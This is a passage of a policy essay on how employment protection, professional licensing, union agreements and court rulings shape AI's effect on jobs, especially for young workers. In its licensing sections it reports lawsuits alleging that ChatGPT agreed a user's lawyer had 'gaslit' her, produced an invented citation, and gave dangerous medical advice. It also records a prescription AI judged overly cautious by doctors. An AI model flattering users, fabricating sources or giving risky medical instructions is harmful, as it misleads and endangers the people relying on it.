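The French figure in the results column is for hires in a year and the Swedish one is for people in work, so the fivefold difference does not mean that France has been hit five times as hard. Hires are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall in hiring can go with a small fall in employment, as the French endings show.

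Even two studies of employment may not be comparable. American payroll researchers estimated the percentage change in the number of young workers. Lodefalk and colleagues used the logarithm of that number plus one, so that they could include employers with no young workers in exposed jobs. By this measure, a firm that goes from two young developers to one counts as losing a third of them, not half, and a firm that had none to begin with shows no change. The smaller Swedish estimate therefore doesn't show that young Swedes fared better than young Americans.

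If we compare only whether young people lost ground, not how much, there is no clear pattern between countries with stronger and weaker protection. Among the strongly protected countries, Sweden, France and South Korea show a loss and Germany a possible one. Among those with less protection, the United States shows a loss and Finland does not. Britain, where new employees have had few rights against dismissal, also shows a loss. A study by Klein Teeselink, cited by Lodefalk and colleagues, found a 5.8 percent fall in junior roles there. Denmark can't be placed because its study wasn't about entry. With so few countries, even a clear pattern could easily be a coincidence. Countries with strict dismissal law also differ from the rest in how they train young people, how fast their economies are growing and how much they use AI.

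### What a better test would look like

A better test would compare employers in the same country that face different rules. Several countries exempt small firms from part of their dismissal law. Italy's stricter rules apply above 15 employees, Germany's main dismissal statute generally applies above ten, and South Korea's ban on dismissal without just cause applies from five. Researchers could calculate the youth gap on each side of the line, as Meng and Chen did for American states with and without right-to-work laws:

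effect of protection = youth gap at firms just above the line − youth gap at firms just below it

If the gap were 12 percent at Italian firms with 16 to 20 employees and 8 percent at those with 11 to 15, protection would account for 4 percentage points. If the gap were the same in both groups, protection would probably not be shifting the burden onto young and temporary workers, at least among small firms.

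Researchers would have to sort firms by their size before ChatGPT's release, because some firms stay small to avoid the stricter rules. They would also need large samples. If each of the two gaps had a margin of error of 3 points, the difference between them would have a margin of about 4.2 points, so an effect of 4 points would be indistinguishable from zero. The answer would apply only to firms near the size threshold, while restructuring costs are highest at companies with thousands of staff.

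Data on AI use at the same firms would make the test much more informative. If firms just above the line used less AI and had a smaller youth gap, protection would be delaying AI adoption. If they used as much AI and had a larger youth gap, protection would be moving the loss onto outsiders.

Researchers could also use reform dates, but a national reform that coincided with ChatGPT's release is not much use unless it affected some employers more than others, as Sweden's did. Until October 2022, only Swedish employers with ten or fewer staff could make exceptions to last-in-first-out, and only for two people. Every employer can now exempt three, so firms with slightly more than ten staff gained the most freedom. If the seniority rule had been keeping young people out, the youth gap since the reform should be smaller in those firms than in firms with ten or slightly fewer. For Spain, researchers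 could run the comparison of provinces that relied more or less on temporary contracts separately for AI-exposed and less exposed occupations.

Britain may soon provide a cleaner test. From January 2027, British employees are due to gain protection against unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. AI is already in wide use, so the reform won't coincide with its arrival. If protection makes employers more reluctant to hire beginners whose work AI can do, hiring of young people should then fall further in occupations exposed to AI than in others. However, employers have known about the change for a year, so the 2026 figures may already reflect some of the effect.

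Any of these tests should count four things separately for young people: open-ended hires, fixed-term hires, conversions from fixed-term to open-ended contracts, and contracts that end without renewal. European payroll and social security records generally contain this information. Daruich and colleagues used such records to trace the effects of Italy's 2001 decree on temporary workers, and the same approach would work for AI.

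## Do professional licences keep AI out, and who pays if they do?

Occupational licences reserve tasks for members of a profession but don't protect any particular member's job. An American hospital can dismiss a doctor with few legal obstacles, but it can't hand the doctor's prescribing to a clerk or, in most states, to software. Licences could therefore hold back AI even where the law gives workers little protection from dismissal.

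So far, professional licences seem to have kept AI out of the last step of the work, such as signing, prescribing and appearing in court, much more than out of the research and drafting that come before it. This protects licence holders but does little for the trainees and assistants who work for them.

### What licensing rules forbid

Licensing law usually combines several rules, and they restrict AI in different ways.

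| Rule | What it forbids | What an AI company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unlicensed provision | Offering the service to the public without a licence | Sell tools to licence holders, or give the public general information |
| Required human sign-off | Acting on work that no licence holder has approved | Do everything up to the approval |
| Limits on ownership | Outsiders owning a practice or sharing its fees | Sell software to a practice, but not buy the practice and keep what the software saves |

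If a chatbot tells a tenant what to file to fight an eviction, the company behind it may be breaking the ban on unlicensed provision. If her lawyer has AI write the filing, then checks and signs it, nobody breaks any of these rules. If the chatbot company wants to buy the lawyer's firm and handle 50,000 evictions a year, the ownership limits block the purchase.

Professions also differ in how much of their work the law reserves for licence holders. American accountants need a licence to sign an audit opinion but not to keep a client's books, so licensing law doesn't prevent software from taking over the bookkeeping.

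### Legal advice without a lawyer

American states ban the unauthorised practice of law, and courts are only beginning to decide whether an AI company can break that ban. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a federal case pending in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that she showed ChatGPT her correspondence with her lawyer, and that it agreed the lawyer had "gaslit" her. She then dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings included one invented citation.

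Nippon is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence, among other things. People may represent themselves, but Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same advice would clearly have broken the law. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice, and that a language model can't have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's other claims require.

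The case may not settle whether Illinois law keeps AI companies out of legal services. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services, and Kalish considers it the obvious one to use against an AI company. Nippon relied instead on an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins, someone else could still sue under the 1917 law.

These bans have long protected lawyers' incomes as well as clients. In 1841, when other states let almost anyone practise, the Illinois Supreme Court defended the state's early restriction as protection for clients against incompetent pretenders. By the end of the century, lawyers also faced competition from corporations that did legal work without them, so a ban on such corporations also protected lawyers' incomes.

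The bans haven't stopped people from using AI on their own. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of filings by people without a lawyer, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Detection software makes mistakes, so the figure is approximate. It also doesn't measure how much work lawyers lost, because many of these people would never have hired a lawyer.

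Almost every state also bars non-lawyers from owning law firms. Arizona abolished that rule in January 2021, and in February 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Utah's Supreme Court began a broader experiment in 2020 that lets it waive both the ownership rule and the ban on unlicensed practice. In *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), a study of both states, Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues found that lawyers still played a central role in the new businesses, and that relaxing the practice ban appeared to matter most for reaching people with little money. This makes sense, because a firm with outside investors still has to pay a lawyer for each piece of advice if only lawyers may give it. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

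### Therapy in Illinois

Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administration and, with the client's written consent, to record or transcribe sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to 10,000 dollars.

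The law exempts self-help materials, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that someone in Chicago tells about their panic attacks, as long as the company doesn't present the chatbot as therapy. States can more easily act against chatbots with a professional title. Pennsylvania has sued over psychiatrist bots on Character.AI, according to *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026), a commentary that urges other states to follow.

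The slightly odd result is that a trained therapist in Illinois faces tight limits on using AI with a client, while that client can talk to a chatbot for as long as they like without a therapist.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a company for one to three years. In January 2026 the health technology company Doctronic began using such a waiver to renew prescriptions by chatbot, a task that state and federal law reserve for licensed professionals. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

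The patient proves their identity and answers questions about their medical history, while the system looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. The pilot covers 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

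Human sign-off is due to be phased out. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the fact. Fierce Healthcare reports that a 10 percent sample will be reviewed in the second phase, with random checks in the third. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every request. The table gives Doctronic's results for the first five months as cases per 100 requests.

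| What the AI recommended | What the first doctor thought | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Found the AI overly cautious | 9 |

A second doctor then checked the renewals that the first had questioned and found most of them acceptable, which left about two per 100 that neither doctor approved. This check could only make the AI look better, because it didn't cover renewals that the first doctor might have approved by mistake. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

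About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers did find weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, since it plans to measure most outcomes in later phases.

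Even so, Utah has expanded the programme. In October 2026 it added three pilots, which cover initial prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The partners include two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, starts at 4.99 dollars a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). In early December another company, Legion Health, still planned to start renewing some psychiatric prescriptions in Utah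 before the end of the year (Constantin, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, 2026).

Doctors have objected to the process as well as the risks. Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic trial from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and 11 of them asked the state to stop it. The five people who oversaw the trial were AI specialists, none of them doctors. The office has since formed a joint working group with the board. A licensed profession normally has a large say in its scope of practice, but here the state changed that scope without consulting the profession.

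The waiver benefits a company and its customers, but not other people who lack a licence. A medical assistant who has processed refill requests for twenty years still can't authorise one. Doctors who work for the company could also benefit. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz expects software to let each doctor manage thousands more patients, which would be good for the doctors who get those jobs but might reduce how many there are.

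Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in states including Iowa and Idaho have proposed formally licensing AI medical services.

### Italy's rule that human work must prevail

Article 13 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, limits AI in "intellectual professions" to instrumental and supporting tasks (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The professional's own intellectual work must prevail, and professionals must give clients clear information about the AI systems they use. These professions include law, medicine, engineering and architecture, according to the employment-law network Ius Laboris. Other articles of the law reserve medical decisions for doctors and judicial decisions for judges.

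MediaLaws' *Trust at the core* presents Article 13 as a way to strengthen trust between professionals and clients. The duty to inform clients may well do that. The requirement that human work prevail is harder to apply, because Article 13 doesn't define what that means. Suppose AI drafts a 30-page contract in a minute and a lawyer spends an hour correcting two pages. The lawyer did nearly all the work if it is measured by time, but very little if it is measured by pages. Article 13 sets no penalty of its own, so its effect will probably depend on how professional bodies and courts interpret it.

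The rule also protects human work but not any particular worker's job, so an Italian law firm could comply by having its partners do the thinking while AI does the drafting in place of its trainees.

### Do licensed professionals use less AI?

Researchers do not seem to have directly compared AI use in licensed and unlicensed occupations. The closest evidence compares occupations by the education they require. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), which classified millions of conversations with Claude, found that use was highest in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree and somewhat lower in those that need the most preparation, most of which require an advanced degree.

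*Who Delegates to AI?* found a similar pattern for AI agents. Among occupations with the same pay, those that require a master's degree or more scored 0.031 points lower on its adoption index than those that require a bachelor's. That is about the gap the paper predicts between two occupations when one pays 2.4 times as much as the other.

Education is a poor proxy for licensing, though. Many states license barbers and electricians, who need no degree, while economists with doctorates need no licence. The type of work also affects how often an occupation appears in the data. Anaesthetists were among the least represented occupations in the Claude data, and *Which Economic Tasks* attributes this kind of gap to physical work. The source of the data matters too, since lawyers rarely publish agent configurations on a site for programmers.

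A fair comparison of licensed and unlicensed workers has to hold their occupations' exposure to AI constant. In the European survey that Henseke analysed, 1.5 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations used generative AI, compared with about 25 percent in the most exposed fifth. Simply comparing lawyers with waiters would make licences appear to increase AI use, because lawyers' work is more exposed.

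*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing the same occupation in industries that had adopted AI to different degrees. Its statistical model removes everything fixed about an occupation, including its licence, so the effect of licensing isn't mistaken for that of AI. This also means the design can't measure what licensing does. Researchers would need to compare the same occupation under different licensing rules, such as nurse practitioners, who must be supervised by a doctor in some American states but not in others.

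Software companies want to sell to licence holders. In October 2026 Microsoft became the fourth large AI company in five months to launch products for legal work, including contract review and drafting, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*. By contrast, drug-refill authorisations do not appear in Anthropic's usage data. This fits the view that licences restrict the final approval more than the preparation, but it is only one task.

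### What licences cost, and who pays

Before AI, economists measured the effects of licensing by comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't. One such study, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022), estimates that licensing an occupation raises average wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and reduces employment in it by 29 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License*.

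So an occupation that would have 1,000 workers without a licence has about 710 with one. Those 710 work slightly longer, so total hours fall by about 27 percent. If the 15 percent applies to hourly pay, the occupation's total pay falls by about 16 percent. The other 290 people have to find different work, though they aren't necessarily unemployed.

Licensing can still be worthwhile if it makes services better. Kleiner and Soltas infer quality from consumers' willingness to pay, which they find rises by 80 percent as much as prices do. If a licence raises the price of a service from 100 dollars to 110, the average customer values the improvement at 8 dollars and is 2 dollars worse off. Higher wages make up for only 60 percent of workers' cost of getting licensed. Overall, licensing destroys about 12 percent of the occupation's surplus, the combined benefit to workers and consumers. Workers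 bear 70 percent of this loss and consumers 30 percent.

Licensing raises workers' pay, but they still lose most from it because the estimate covers a whole career, including years of training. Newcomers have all of that training ahead of them, while current licence holders have finished it and keep the higher wage. Abolishing the licence might therefore hurt current holders even if it helped workers in the long run, so they have good reason to defend it.

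These figures don't apply directly to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. States tend to agree on licensing occupations where the danger to the public is greatest, so licensing probably brings larger benefits there than in the occupations Kleiner and Soltas studied. Their data also predate generative AI. In some services, AI seems likely to help people without a licence do good work, so banning them would keep a larger amount of useful work off the market. In others, it seems likely to fill the market with convincing but wrong advice, which would make a licence a more valuable sign of quality.

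Nurse practitioners offer better evidence about licensing in medicine. These nurses have advanced training, and some states let them treat patients and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent. They found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums, two rough measures of safety.

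Emergency care gave a different result. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared nurse practitioners and doctors in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions in the following month. But performance varied so much within each profession that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time.

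Renewing a stable patient's prescription is more like a check-up than an emergency, so the evidence on nurses is mildly encouraging for Utah's renewals. It is less encouraging for first prescriptions there, and it doesn't cover errors that only software would make.

### A law office where a human still signs

A hypothetical law office has one partner, two trainees and a paralegal. It prepares 800 commercial leases a year for a fixed fee of 600 dollars each. Each lease takes six hours of drafting by the trainees and the paralegal, and two hours of review by the partner, the only person allowed to sign off on it. Everyone works 1,600 hours a year, and each of the three drafters costs 80,000 dollars a year.

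Then the office buys an AI system that costs 20 dollars per lease and cuts drafting from six hours to two. The law still requires the partner's review. The partner's income below is before rent and other overheads.

| Situation | Leases a year | Drafters needed | Fee ($) | Partner's income ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 800 | 3 | 600 | 240,000 |
| AI drafts, fee unchanged | 800 | 1 | 600 | 384,000 |
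| AI drafts, competition lowers the fee | 800 | 1 | 420 | 240,000 |
| AI drafts, review takes 2.5 hours | 640 | 0.8 | 600 | 307,200 |
| AI drafts, review takes 1 hour, lower fee | 1,600 | 2 | 420 | 480,000 |

The saving is 144,000 dollars a year if the partner's review takes as long as before. Competition between offices determines whether the partner or the clients get that saving. Either way, two of the three drafters lose their jobs.

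In many industries, lower prices bring in more customers and restore some of the lost work. Here the partner's time limits how far that can go:

most leases per year = partner's hours ÷ review hours per lease

If each review takes two hours, the office can't handle more than 800 leases, however cheap drafting becomes. If AI drafts contain subtle mistakes and take longer to check, the office serves 160 fewer clients, yet the partner still earns more than before. If review takes only an hour and demand doubles, the office needs two drafters. To bring back all three drafters, it would have to cut review to 40 minutes and find 2,400 clients.

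The example assumes that the office can't hire another licensed lawyer. A growing office would try to, which would raise demand for people who already have a licence and could restore some drafting jobs.

Fixed fees also make AI more attractive to the partner than it is in much of the profession. Suppose the office instead charged clients 150 dollars an hour for a drafter who costs it 50. It would then lose 100 dollars of profit for each hour that AI saves, or about 320,000 dollars a year in total. Such a firm has reason to delay AI, raise its rates or switch to fixed fees. It isn't allowed to bill for the time the work used to take. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that the Alabama State Bar encourages lawyers to use AI but tells them to be open with clients about it so as not to inflate bills. Large clients can check for inflated bills or do the drafting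 themselves with the same software, but a family buying its only home probably can't do either.

### Trainees, paralegals and other assistants

The licence makes the partner in this office an insider. The paralegal is an outsider, even with years of experience, and trainees are in between. An office that expects to need another partner has a reason to keep a trainee, even at a temporary loss. It has no such reason to keep a paralegal, so paralegals might lose more. But a skilled paralegal with good software could do the drafting that trainees used to do, for less pay. Both effects are inferred from the example, and hiring data could show which is larger.

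A few states, such as Arizona and Utah, license some non-lawyers to advise clients on limited matters, such as family disputes. An experienced paralegal with such a licence could use AI to compete with lawyers instead of depending on them for work.

Where a profession requires supervised practice before it grants a licence, losing a traineeship does more damage than losing a job. Aspiring lawyers in Italy must complete an 18-month traineeship, and aspiring solicitors in England and Wales need two years of qualifying work, so existing members control who enters. If AI makes trainees less useful and firms take on fewer, law graduates can't get around this by working for less at a start-up or advising clients on their own. American lawyers need no traineeship, so they can at least open their own office.

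Evidence on junior hiring in law doesn't yet show much harm, but it is getting old. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93 percent of 2024 American law graduates whose outcomes it knew had a job ten months after graduating, the highest share it had recorded. Large firms recruit many of their graduates about two years before they start, so some of those offers came before ChatGPT. Legal AI has also improved greatly since then. The figure also leaves out paralegals who didn't go to law school.

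AI's effect on the number of junior staff is no easier to isolate in other professions. The number of Americans graduating in accounting had been falling for years before generative AI, so a drop in junior accountants could reflect fewer applicants. In American medicine, the number of hospital training places, many of them publicly funded, limits how many new doctors can start. AI could therefore change junior doctors' work long before it changes their numbers.

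### Are clients safer with a licence, and compared with what?

The best argument for licensing is that clients often can't judge professional work, even afterwards. A tenant who loses in court may never learn that a better argument existed. A licence guarantees some training, and it means there is a person whom the client can sue and the profession can discipline. Software has no licence to revoke, and companies such as OpenAI dispute that they are responsible for their software's advice.

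Lawsuits against OpenAI suggest how serious the harm from AI medical advice could be. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for her to come off the medication that kept her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lung. These are allegations, and single cases can't show how often AI advice goes wrong or how often it gets someone to a doctor in time.

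Licence holders misuse AI too. Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* reports that a federal judge in Florida described a company's motion as "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst". The lawyer's licence did not prevent the bad filing, but the judge knew whom to warn, and a lawyer who expects to return to court has good reason to be more careful. Required sign-off works only if the person signing has enough time to check, and a partner may not if the office uses AI mainly to have the same partner sign more documents.

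Many people have no professional they could use instead of AI. In its 2022 *Justice Gap* report, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. If a rule against unlicensed advice also blocks AI, they may get no advice at all.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a costly mistake happens in 2 of every 100 cases with a lawyer, 10 with a chatbot and 40 with no help. Banning the chatbot would prevent 8 mistakes per 100 people who then use a lawyer instead, and cause 30 per 100 people who then get no help. The ban would reduce mistakes overall only if fewer than about 21 percent of the people it affects went without help. Nobody seems to have measured all three error rates for the same kind of case. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally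 bad, which might be reasonable for parking fines but not for epilepsy medication.

Doctronic makes the same argument for renewals. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. But that 30 percent includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal wouldn't help them. Utah hasn't yet published the figure that matters most for judging its waiver, which is the number of people who would otherwise have missed doses.

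## Whom do union agreements and court rulings on automation protect?

Most union agreements and court rulings on automation protect people who already have the jobs. A licence also protects whoever does the reserved task next, but a promise not to dismiss current staff ends when they retire. Some unions have instead tied protection to a machine or a task, which can help newcomers too.

### The Pacific docks in 1960

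By the 1950s, dockworkers on the US Pacific coast had won rules that kept loads small and crews large and required some cargo to be handled twice. In October 1960 their union, the ILWU, gave up most of these rules in return for money and security. PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union's contract with the employers' association, allowed employers to change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". If the two sides couldn't agree on the crew size for a new method, the employer could impose its own number while an arbitrator considered the dispute. Employers could not speed up individual men's work or lower safety standards.

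Employers agreed to pay 5 million dollars a year for five and a half years. With the 1.5 million already collected, that made a fund of 29 million. Part of it guaranteed dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, though not if trade declined. The rest paid for other benefits, including early retirement. If the union broke the deal by stopping work, employers could withhold up to 13,650 dollars a day, nearly one day's share of the annual payment.

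The guarantee covered "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition". Employers therefore didn't have to replace anyone who left, and men who joined later had no claim. The Wikipedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* describes three ranks of dockworkers. Fully registered "A" men belonged to the union and were offered work first. Partly registered "B" men got work when there were not enough A men, and received ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but nothing from the new fund. Casual workers ranked below both groups.

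This order of hiring protected A men even without the fund. Suppose a port needs 100 men a day and hires 70 A men, 20 B men and 10 casuals. If machines cut the number needed to 80, the casuals lose all their work, the B men lose half of theirs, and the A men lose none. The guarantee would pay nothing, because nobody it covers has lost hours.

The fund never had to pay the hours guarantee, largely because the Vietnam War brought more cargo to the Pacific ports. B men could also move up as A men retired, so their position was partly a waiting list. But they had little say over who was promoted or removed. In 1963 the union and employers in San Francisco promoted many B men and removed 82 others from the register for alleged breaches of the rules.

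The deal also didn't settle the matter for long. In 1971 the union began a strike, mainly over mechanised freight handling, that closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days.

### A new job for each crane

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts belong to a different union, the ILA, which opposed automation more strongly in 2024. They went on strike for three days that October and returned after employers offered a 62 percent pay rise over six years. According to Fortune (2025), this would raise the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025.

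Under the longshore agreement described in Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, employers may not introduce equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". If employers and the union disagree over other new technology, an arbitrator decides. Employers must also add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use.

The new jobs don't replace all the old ones. Suppose a port runs ten ordinary cranes over three shifts. With one operator per crane on each shift, it employs 30 operators. If one person can operate five semi-automated cranes by video, the port needs only six. The ten added jobs bring the total to 16, and in New Jersey they will be in crane maintenance rather than operation.

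Even so, this clause probably does more for outsiders than the 1960 guarantee did. When someone in a job that came with a crane retires, a new worker can fill it. Schuler (2025), in *Done Deal*, reports that the contract also gives new workers faster pay rises. Outsiders still depend on how the union and employers choose among applicants, and the clause doesn't require a port to add jobs if it buys no cranes.

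The contract also preserves a royalty on containers that shippers have paid dockworkers since 1960 because containers reduced the need for labour. Employers had been keeping half of the royalty on cargo above a certain tonnage, but workers will now receive the full amount. At busy ports this could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker. The royalty therefore gives current dockworkers a share of the gains from automation, but gives nothing to people who might otherwise have had dock jobs.

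The number of people the contract covers is unclear. Fortune gives 45,000 dockworkers, while FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* gives 24,000 in container handling. Nearly 99 percent of voters approved the contract, but people waiting for a dock job had no vote.

### The Hollywood writers

Most film and television writers are outsiders by contract type, because they move from one short job to the next. But their union, the Writers Guild of America, won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months. LPM (2023) reports that 99 percent of those voting approved the resulting contract.

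The 2023 terms govern how studios may use AI when they employ a writer. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and must tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI. It also may not use an AI draft to reduce the writer's credit, or pay only the lower rewrite rate to someone hired to turn that draft into a screenplay. These rules apply equally to veterans and to writers on their first job.

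However, they do not require a studio to commission a script. The contract's minimum number of writers for most television series is closer to the dockworkers' crane clause, because it requires a certain number of jobs. But a studio can meet the minimum by hiring only experienced writers, and it can reduce the total number of jobs required by making fewer series.

The Guild renewed the contract in April 2026 without a strike. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) describes it as mostly about the union's health plan, with a few new AI protections. It runs until May 2030, four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time for rules about AI. About 90 percent of voters approved it, but Screen Daily reports that only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. Turnout may have been low because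 writers had become less worried about AI, or because there was no strike to end.

### Chinese rulings on AI dismissals

Chinese courts and arbitrators have ruled against several employers who dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs. The table covers three cases, drawing on The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* (2026), Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* and 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026). In the last of these, a judge explains the Guangzhou ruling.

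| City | Worker | Time in the job | What the employer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Liu, map data collector | 15 years | Switched to automated collection and closed the department | Dismissal unlawful |
| Guangzhou | Wei, graphic designer | More than 3 years | Abolished the post and created broader design posts | About 35,000 yuan on top of 41,000 already paid |
| Hangzhou | Zhou, checker of AI answers | Just over 2 years | Offered a lower post at 40 percent less pay, which Zhou refused | More than 260,000 yuan (38,000 dollars) |

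All three employers relied on Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The usual examples are natural disasters and relocations forced by a change in the law. The courts or arbitrators in all three cases reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI. The Beijing arbitrators added that the employer was passing the ordinary risk of technical change on to the worker, according to Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025).

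The Chinese rulings limit when employers can replace workers with AI, but headlines that call them a ban go too far. Chen Shiyuan, the judge who explained the Guangzhou case, said courts should decide case by case whether AI's effect on a job was unforeseeable, irresistible and beyond the employer's control. They should also ask whether the job's function had permanently disappeared and whether training or a transfer could have kept the worker employed. Wei's employer still needed designers and could not show that it had offered training or seriously discussed another post. In Hangzhou, the court also held that a 40 percent pay cut made the alternative job unreasonable (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*).

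Article 41 of the same law also allows large layoffs because of major technological innovation, if the employer has first tried to change the workers' contracts. The employer must consult staff, notify the authorities and give priority to keeping people with open-ended or longer fixed-term contracts. A company that replaces a whole department with AI might therefore be able to dismiss staff lawfully, and the law would favour insiders in deciding who stays.

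When an employer loses, the compensation it owes depends heavily on the worker's length of service. Severance is normally one month's pay per year of service, and the amount doubles if the dismissal was unlawful. By that formula Wei was owed about eight months' pay and Liu about 31, unless a cap for high earners applied. An employer willing to break the law to save money would therefore dismiss its newest staff first. A worker can ask for the job back instead of compensation, but Zhou and Wei both received money.

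These cases all concern people who already had jobs. An employer that lets a fixed-term contract run out, or never advertises a vacancy, doesn't have to show that circumstances changed. The rulings may discourage hiring for work that AI might soon do, because they raise the expected cost of dismissing someone later. Nobody seems to have tested this. In March 2026 urban youth unemployment was 15.3 percent, and the government was encouraging firms to adopt AI.

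### Spanish and Italian rulings

A Spanish judge reached a result similar to that of China's courts, although The Next Web claims that no Western country has ruled as they have. Juzgado de lo Social n.º 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria's *Sentencia 470/2019* (2019) concerns a tourism company that replaced an employee with a payment-collection program, which ran overnight on working days and around the clock on holidays. The judge found the dismissal unfair because the company had not shown that it was in difficulty. The judge also held that the company could not justify a dismissal by pointing to a staff surplus it had created by introducing a bot.

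This reasoning has not become the norm in Spain. In *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones (suspensivas y extintivas) de la plantilla* ("Artificial intelligence and workforce restructuring"), Beltran de Heredia Ruiz (2026) calls the ruling controversial. In his survey, he finds that Spanish courts have mostly judged automation by ordinary dismissal rules and often accepted new software as a valid reason for dismissal.

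In September 2025 a higher court in Valladolid upheld the dismissal of a translator who had worked for the same firm since 2007. L&E Global's *Spain* (2026) reports that the court accepted evidence of falling sales and of losses linked to AI. The firm's clients had started using AI to translate for themselves. The Chinese courts might also have accepted these grounds for dismissal, since the firm had not chosen the change.

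A draughtsman in Bilbao won his case because the evidence did not support his employer's claims about AI. The employer claimed in his dismissal letter that software would do his work in half the time, and that three licences cost 4,725 euros a year, compared with his salary of 29,871. In Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao's *Sentencia 252/2026* (2026), the judge found that staff barely used the software. The technical report on the company's use of AI dated from months after the dismissal. An internal document from before the dismissal showed that managers wanted to drop certain workers because of their "characteristics and attitudes".

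The company must either reinstate the draughtsman and pay his lost wages, or pay him 5,878 euros on top of the 6,453 he has already received. Either side can appeal. The extra payment is less than two and a half months' salary, so it would hardly have deterred the company if the software had worked as claimed in the letter.

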